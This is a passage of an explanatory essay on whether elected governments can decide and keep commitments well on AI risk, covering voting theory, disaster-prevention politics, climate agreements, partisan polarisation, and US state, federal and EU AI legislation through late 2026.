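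Voters are also less certain to do better than chance on unfamiliar questions. People can be right about most things they vote on and still be wrong about a particular kind of problem. Many past alarms about new technology were exaggerated, so someone who judges AI by that experience will underestimate the danger if AI is different, while someone who judges it by science fiction may overestimate it. The theorem can't show which of them is right, and it applies only where there is a right answer. Whether a given system would escape its developers' control is a question of fact, but how much risk to accept for faster medical progress is partly a question of values.

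The theorem also doesn't settle whether to leave such questions to experts. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a committee with two people who are each right 60% of the time. The committee's majority is right only about 79% of the time. But the majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time does better than the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better. It also gives the usual reply that nobody can identify the most competent people reliably enough to justify excluding everyone else.

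*Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) makes a different case for including many people in decisions. Its argument depends on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see problems and look for solutions. In the film *12 Angry Men*, one juror has a vague doubt about a murder case that the others think is settled. As they argue, different jurors notice different flaws in the evidence, and they reach a verdict that none of them would have reached alone. Landemore thinks this diversity matters more than the average member's ability, and that the simplest way to get it is to include more people. She would prefer to choose representatives by lottery.

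Landemore builds on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers take turns improving a solution until none of them can make it better. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, whereas a large enough random group finds the best answer. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions practically contain the conclusion. They guarantee that for any imperfect solution, somebody in the population can improve it, and a large enough random group will include that person. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also attacks Landemore's use of the result, and *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) questions whether a result about Hong and Page's problem-solvers applies to real democracies.

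That step is especially hard to justify for AI. In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers all recognise a better solution as soon as someone proposes it, but people who disagree about AI often can't tell whether a proposed rule would make things better or worse. Landemore also concedes that majority rule will amplify citizens' mistakes if they share the same prejudices, though she doubts that this happens often in a free society that encourages dissent.

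### Voter ignorance

Some critics think voters are too poorly informed, or too biased, for democracies to decide well. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters are worse than ignorant because they confidently hold the same misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out as random guesses might. The philosopher Jason Brennan divides most voters into "hobbits", who know little about politics, and "hooligans", who know more but are biased towards their own side. He would give more power to people who know more, for example through an exam for voters.

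The legal scholar Ilya Somin puts more weight on incentives. In *A Flawed Attack on "Libertarian Elitism" About Voter Ignorance*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he estimates that one vote has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Learning about politics takes time and almost never changes the result, so most people are rational not to bother. Somin notes that many voters don't know which party controls each house of Congress, and that they punish politicians for droughts and reward them for local sports teams' wins.

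A voter who cares about other people has a stronger reason to learn about politics. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 330 million Americans $1,000 better off. A 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the election is worth far less than a cent to the voter personally, but about $5,500 to the country. A review of Brennan's *Against Democracy* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that concern for the common good weakens his explanation of voter ignorance, and that he overplays the negative evidence. Political scientists have also pointed to experiments in which people changed their minds when they saw new evidence. Somin accepts that this sometimes happens, but says real voters rarely look for opposing views.

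The critics' remedies don't suit AI very well. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and researchers disagree widely about the risk, so it would be hard to write Brennan's exam or to trust the people who passed it. Somin wants people to make more decisions by "voting with their feet", for example by moving to a state with better policies, because that gives them a reason to inform themselves. But nobody can move away from a worldwide catastrophe, and moving to another state doesn't stop a company elsewhere from taking risks with everyone's safety.

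### Do voters reward prevention?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in the 3,141 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no measurable effect on votes.

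Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. In the cycle that ended in 2000, the federal government spent $34.50 a person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. Another dollar a person for preparedness, or $291 million in all, would have left the public about $4 billion better off if the extra projects had worked as well as the existing ones. They probably wouldn't have worked quite as well, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first.

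Voters responded more to who received the money than to when it was spent. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, and hardly any preparedness spending takes that form. Simple impatience doesn't explain the result, because relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

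Later research seriously challenges the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked to choose, 69% put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or hadn't raised spending, and they knew that any increase meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending on prevention improved a governor's ratings 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Respondents again prioritized prevention in a second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about COVID-19.

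Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such measures on all subjects over a similar period. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because there were only eleven measures and legislatures put some of them on the ballot just after a disaster.

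Both results can be true. The people in the survey knew what each governor had done, whereas in a real election few voters hear about a strengthened levee, and nobody sees the flood it prevented. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think voters care more about relief after a disaster than preparation for one. If lack of information is the main problem, politicians could win votes by publicising their work on prevention. That would be harder with AI, because people who doubted the danger could always say nothing would have happened anyway.

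A disaster makes prevention more popular, but often only for a while. In January 2005, experts called the flood defences of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% ranked hurricane protection as their top concern in rebuilding. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller than it looks. Earlier, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government had begun building an improved levee system for the city. It planned to finish by 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

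Democracies sometimes make sacrifices now for benefits that are decades away. In 1983 the US Congress voted to raise the age for a full public pension from 65 to 67, in steps that end in 2027. After a flood in 1953 killed over 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch spent more than forty years building dams and storm barriers. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argued that governments invest in the future when they feel fairly safe from losing the next election, trust that the benefits will arrive, and can win the support of powerful interest groups.

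AI meets these conditions less well than pensions do. Actuaries could calculate the American pension shortfall years ahead, and by 1983 the main fund was months from being unable to pay benefits on time. The Dutch had already experienced the flood. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, and interest groups can use that uncertainty to argue for delay.

### Recovering from mistakes

In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), the political theorist David Runciman studied seven crises between 1918 and 2008 and argued that democracies are better at recovering from crises than at avoiding them. They keep experimenting, and they can drop a failed policy or leader without bringing down the system. But each escape makes them more confident that they will get through the next crisis, so they let problems grow until they have to act.

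Runciman's thesis fits the history of the levees, but looking only at democracies that still exist can overstate how often democracies survive crises, because those are the ones that recovered. Germany was a democracy in 1932 and a dictatorship a year later, and it became a democracy again only after losing a world war.

The ability to recover from errors does not help when an error cannot be undone. Even a very resilient country becomes more likely to fail at least once as it faces more crises. If it has a 95% chance of recovering from each of ten crises, its chance of recovering from all ten is only about 60%. When a single failure could be irreversible, confidence based on past recoveries is risky, because a country will have recovered from every earlier crisis when it first fails.

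But smaller crises might come first. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following autumn they had set up a direct communications link and banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The crisis frightened both governments without killing many people. Democracies may respond well to similar crises involving AI, but they won't get the chance if the first serious accident is irreversible.

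Recovery from mistakes also depends on the public being able to remove a government and on the government's need for its people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI ends that need. Throughout history, the people who controlled money and the state have depended on a large population to work and fight for them. If AI and robots did both, this elite would have less reason to pay for public schools or share power. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a prediction. If it happened, we could infer little about democracies' chances of correcting mistakes about AI from their record in earlier crises.

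### How domestic politics affects promises abroad

A government that decides well at home still has to convince other countries that it will keep its word. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who break public commitments suffer political losses at home, which he called audience costs. Suppose a government would gain 3 from breaking an agreement but lose support worth 5. Other countries that know this can expect it to comply. Voters can remove democratic leaders more easily than subjects can remove dictators, so democracies should find it easier to make believable promises.

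The evidence is mixed on whether leaders face "audience costs", a loss of public support for breaking commitments. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened another country and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. In a 2011 study of real crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders usually avoided threats they couldn't get out of, and that the public cared more about the policy itself than about consistency. Any loss of support also depends on the audience, since a leader who promised voters to leave an agreement may lose more support by staying in it.

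In 1988, Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games, in which a government bargains with other governments at one level and with its own legislature, parties and interest groups at the other. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the range of agreements it would ratify, and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose one country's legislature will accept an AI treaty only if it allows at least 4 inspections a year, and the other country will accept at most 10. They can agree on any number from 4 to 10. If the first legislature insists on at least 8, the range narrows to 8 to 10, but its negotiators will probably get a better deal. If it insists on at least 12, there is no deal, even if both leaders want one.

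A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory, argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their views move further apart. Having more veto players should therefore make a country's promises harder to give but more durable, provided that withdrawing also requires their consent. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, but in practice a president can withdraw from one alone. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected.

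### Climate promises

Climate change is a useful test of democratic promises because the temptation to free ride is strong. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on its political commitment to limiting climate change, and separately on how well it performed on emissions. Allowing for income and other factors, a move from China's level of democracy to Canada's raised the commitment score by about 0.19 but the score for emission levels by only about 0.06. It had no clear effect on whether emissions were rising or falling.

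Democracies thus had a wider gap between their climate commitments and their results. Norway scored 0.83 for commitment, while its emissions per person rose by 1.8% a year. Democracies did worse than other countries at holding down emissions from transport, perhaps because elected politicians hesitate to restrict driving. Part of the gap may be misleading, however, because a country can appear to perform well without any climate policy. North Korea's emissions per person fell by 4.6% a year in a period when its economy collapsed. The data also end in 2004, before most countries had made serious efforts to cut emissions.

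Democracies also differ in how much they cut emissions. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2020) found that democracy was associated with lower emissions only where corruption was low. A democracy with weak regulators could therefore sign an ambitious AI agreement and fail to enforce it on its own companies.

The American record on the Paris Agreement shows how quickly a promise can change with the government:

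| President | Decision | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Joined in September 2016 | November 2016 |
| Donald Trump | Announced withdrawal in June 2017 | 4 November 2020 |
| Joe Biden | Rejoined on his first day in office, in January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Donald Trump | Ordered withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

American domestic politics had shaped the agreement from the start. In the last hours of the Paris talks, the US delegation objected to a sentence saying that rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. Such a legal duty would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which Obama couldn't get, so the negotiators changed the word to "should". In Putnam's terms, they kept the agreement inside the American win-set. But because Obama had joined without the Senate, no senator had voted for the agreement,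 and none had to defend it later.

Audience costs didn't deter Trump, because he had campaigned against the Paris Agreement and was keeping a promise to his supporters. The exit rules slowed him down. No country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took another year, so the United States formally left the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, and rejoined within four months. By 2025 the three years had long passed, and the second withdrawal took only a year.

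A domestic law lasts longer, since repealing it normally takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Even so, in July 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of the clean-energy subsidies that a Democratic one had passed in 2022.

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. The agreement requires so little of its members that the others had little to gain by leaving. An AI agreement that required China to slow down would not survive an American exit as easily. China would have to consider whether the next American president would honor it, and might demand most of the benefits early or refuse to give up anything it couldn't quickly recover.

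### Would autocracies do better?

Autocracies can act quickly because fewer people and institutions can block a decision. In January 2020, China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and built a hospital there in under two weeks. Autocratic leaders also tend to stay in power longer. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and in that time the United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats, like democratic leaders, can be punished at home for backing down from a public threat, when a party or an army is strong enough to remove them.

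The ability to act quickly doesn't help if warnings arrive late. Three weeks before the lockdown, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. China's strict controls then kept deaths low for two years. But the government kept the controls long after the virus had become too infectious to contain, and dropped them abruptly in December 2022, when many people over 80 still lacked a full course of vaccine. Democracies did not all do better. More than a million Americans died, while South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand kept deaths low in the first two years.

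The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is an extreme example of uncorrected error. Local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, and Landemore counts his work among the evidence that democracies decide well. Sen also pointed out that Indian democracy prevented famines but tolerated widespread everyday hunger, which killed people less visibly. Democracies therefore seem best at correcting errors that get news coverage.

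There is also a theoretical reason to expect less protection from autocrats. Bättig and Bernauer explain that a dictator needs the support of only a small group and can win it with private favours, while an elected leader needs millions of supporters and must offer benefits everyone shares, such as clean air. Ruling elites can also move away from pollution. They couldn't escape a worldwide AI catastrophe, so on this issue an autocrat's interests may be closer to the public's than usual.

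Other countries find it harder to believe what an autocracy reports about itself than what a democracy does. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government took two days to announce the accident, and did so after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A democracy has journalists, courts and opposition politicians who can expose a false report, so its statements deserve more trust. That advantage shrinks when the subject is secret. The US government hid the atomic bomb project from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, more than three years after Soviet spies began reporting on the project.

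## Does political polarisation stop elected governments from acting on AI?

Opposition parties help a democracy find its mistakes, but they can also stop it from acting. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of polarisation that make deadlock more likely. In issue polarisation, the parties disagree more about policy. In affective polarisation, their supporters dislike and distrust each other, sometimes even when they want similar policies.

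The two kinds of polarisation block laws in different ways. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise keep the debate open (a filibuster). In a case of issue polarisation, suppose 41 senators block a bill requiring safety tests for AI because they believe the tests would do more harm than good. The bill's sponsors may win some of them over by weakening it. Now suppose that all 100 senators like the bill, but the minority party's voters hate the other party and would punish their senators for giving it a victory more than they would reward them for the tests. Those senators will vote no, and weakening the bill won't change their minds. Most of the evidence on AI concerns issue polarisation.

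### How AI became a party issue

In 2024 the leaders of the US House of Representatives set up an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. By June 2026 the parties had divided over AI. That month NOTUS, a Washington news site, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the other party's usual view.

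NOTUS used its own judgement to sort members of Congress, and it left out more than half of them, probably those with the least to say about AI. It also moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. The real gap may therefore be smaller, though its direction is clear.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what turns AI into a party issue. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded.

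| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in driverless vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

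The legislators agreed that AI was risky but disagreed about how strictly to regulate it. They also disagreed about AI in fields where the parties were already divided, such as policing.

Jacobson and colleagues followed laws through three state legislatures and identified four possible triggers of partisanship: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

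How a problem is defined can affect whether legislators agree to act on it, as happened with Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to fix. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts relied on the software, also helped the bill.

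In Illinois, partisan opposition to regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. In 2019, both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it contained no means of enforcement.

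A strict rule doesn't always divide the parties more than a mild one. In 2021 Colorado passed a law requiring insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination. Insurance associations and civil rights groups took opposite sides, no academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. In 2022 the state passed a stricter law that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it, the police and other users of the technology were divided or absent, and some Republicans voted for it.

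Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Both parties can vote for a duty to inform people about AI, one because it hopes to add stronger rules later and the other because it hopes to avoid them. This account is plausible, but it rests on four cases and a survey that only about 2% of legislators answered. Every bill in the case studies became law, so the study can't show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing.

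If the account is right, the parties should find it easier to agree on catastrophic risk than on racial bias, because it is a new problem that is not associated with either party. But the measures that would reduce it, such as compulsory audits and the power to block a release, are formal regulation, and the parties were far apart on that in the survey.

### Why some states act and others don't

In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) compared 385 state AI bills from January 2023 to October 2025. They looked for combinations of conditions associated with many or few bills. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a fairly young population, and high incomes with a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states introduced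 few bills, as did states whose populations were both older and poorer.

They conclude that a state can face two barriers to regulating AI. A poor state may lack the money and staff to write and enforce rules, and even a rich state may oppose them for ideological reasons. Federal money or a ready-made law could help a state that lacks resources, but a state that opposes regulation would leave them unused.

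The study counts bills that legislators introduced, and most bills never pass. It also seems to define AI bills narrowly. A technology trade group counted 1,134 AI bills in 2025 alone, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some conservative states do regulate AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists Texas with California, Colorado and New York as states with broad, risk-based AI laws. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

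### What voters think

Republican and Democratic voters are closer together on AI than their representatives. At the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults said "too fast" and 8% "too slow". The party gap was larger in that poll, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast" (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

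The polls used different questions, so the widening from 5 to 22 points may not be real. But a wider gap would make sense if voters follow party leaders, because Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" ten days before the September poll began. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found similar gaps. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

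Voters don't yet see AI as either party's issue. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers. Politicians therefore risk less by working with the other party on AI than on issues where voters have taken sides.

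### Why there is still no federal law

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, proposed by House Republicans, from a budget bill. The vote shows that almost no senator wanted to stop the states from regulating AI, but it didn't require senators to agree on any rule. It is therefore not proof that the parties can agree on AI, although it is often cited as such.

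Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI, though most want more regulation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation in an October 2026 survey. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28% of respondents chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician can safely promise to act on AI, but any particular bill will disappoint many of the people who wanted action.

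Politicians also risk little by doing nothing about AI, because voters care more about other issues. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These can both be true, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. Those votes put pressure on politicians to restrict data centres, but not necessarily to regulate the AI that companies train in them.

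Campaign money is harder to assess. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main political group funded by AI investors and executives, said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Such a fund can influence Congress without being spent, because members who fear becoming a target may stay quiet. But by 6 November, industry groups had spent $27.9 million on the elections, less than the $44.4 million spent by groups that wanted stricter rules, according to Gage's figures. Leading the Future also lost the only competitive race it entered in the general election, in South Carolina. All eleven candidates opposed by two of the pro-regulation groups lost too, though the election was so one-sided that it is hard to know how much the money mattered. Fear of the industry's money may explain some of the inaction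 before November, but it should explain less of any inaction after it.

Democrats also had a tactical reason to wait. *Tech* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, described the problem in March, after the White House published its ideas for a federal law. Democrats who expected to win the House could get a better deal by waiting until 2027, and Lieu, one of their leaders, thought they should wait. Republicans, by contrast, had an incentive to make concessions while they still held power. This kind of delay can happen whenever one side expects more seats after the next election, even if the parties don't dislike each other or disagree much about AI.

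### The argument from China

Politicians in both parties say the United States is in an AI race with China, but they draw different conclusions from it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reports that Republicans have used the race to argue for fewer regulations, quicker permits and more coal power for data centres, while the Democrat Gregory Meeks used it to criticise the Trump administration for letting China buy some less advanced AI chips.

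Voters seem less moved by competition with China. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

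The argument has some force, since an American law doesn't bind Chinese companies, but how much depends on what the law requires. Reporting an incident takes a company a few days of work, so requiring it can't shrink the American lead much, whereas a long halt to training could. People who cite China against all regulation ignore this difference. The argument wins support from both parties most easily when the measure restricts China rather than American developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by the start of December 2026, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding tighter limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

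### What elected governments have done

While Congress was deadlocked, states and the European Union passed AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws.

| Law | Main requirements | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
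| New York RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, duties for makers of general-purpose models, and rules for high-risk uses | Bans and general-purpose duties apply; high-risk rules delayed |

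All three states lean Democratic, which is consistent with the Brookings study. Their laws still affect the whole country, because anyone can read the safety framework a company publishes to comply with California's law. The laws rely mainly on disclosure, and only Illinois requires outside checks of what companies disclose.

States can also scale back their own AI laws. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024, and in May 2026 its Democratic governor signed a replacement based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the earlier law. Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge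 state AI laws, and had made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The EU delayed some of its rules too. The requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The EU postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their regulators, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, not because of party conflict.

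The delay has limited effect on frontier AI, because makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Some critics think the EU should have relaxed the law further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act regulates too much and that the changes only gave the EU more time.

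Claims Journal reports that on 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and the company leaders' own warnings about the danger. If they won, a judge would impose a far stricter policy than any legislature has passed.

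### Licensing without a law

The US government's strongest measures on frontier AI have come from the executive branch rather than Congress. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government up to 30 days to test a new model before they share it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the order expressly forbids turning the tests into a compulsory licence.

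Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early August, the administration finished a testing framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026) also calls the result a licensing system in practice. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details.

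Polarisation in Congress therefore didn't stop the government from acting, but it helped leave the decisions to the president. That has made action much quicker, but it has also drawn criticism from both left and right. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking, which allows public comment and court review. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the government can punish an AI company without a specific law or published reasons. One official said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that didn't "cooperate". A future president could use the same powers against a company whose model seemed politically biased.

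According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the system also depends on developers' cooperation and leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, so it does little about the leading Chinese ones. It may not last either, because it was set up by an executive order, which a new president can cancel without Congress. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI.

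### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need the following votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
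| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 at most |

Hashim expects a strict law in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory tests and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that Trump himself might sign the law. National Law Review is more cautious, because the administration has opposed binding safety rules and Democrats disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, given how many Republican voters think AI is moving too fast. Winning over the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder, so a strict law probably needs Trump's consent. Democrats could make him less willing to veto the rules by attaching them to a bill he wants, such as the defence budget.

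The main bill so far is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their first draft, in June, would have overridden some state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and she has added audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November. A stronger bill may now pass the House without him, but it will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

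Some obstacles lie within the winning party. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, has considered a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it because they would lose control of the subject. Democrats could also split over how far to go on AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won in November and that they have little consensus on AI.

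### Can laws keep up?

Even a legislature that agrees may act too slowly. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person, now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 11 times in 39 months, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a year of full-time work.

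AI progress was slower while the EU was legislating. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it doubled between five and six times during the legislative process, roughly a fifty-fold increase. Even this slower progress disrupted the process. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

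The table applies the 2026 rate to other decisions.

| Decision | Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 11 | About 2,000-fold |
| Three-year ban on some state laws in the June draft | 36 months | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| EU Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 2.3 | About 5-fold |
| US testing framework, from executive order to final version | 2 months | 0.6 | About 1.5-fold |

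The EU took only eight months to amend its AI law. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. That deadline forced lawmakers to hurry. Changing a few dates in an existing law is also easier than writing 100 new articles, which is a reason to pass a basic law early and improve it later.

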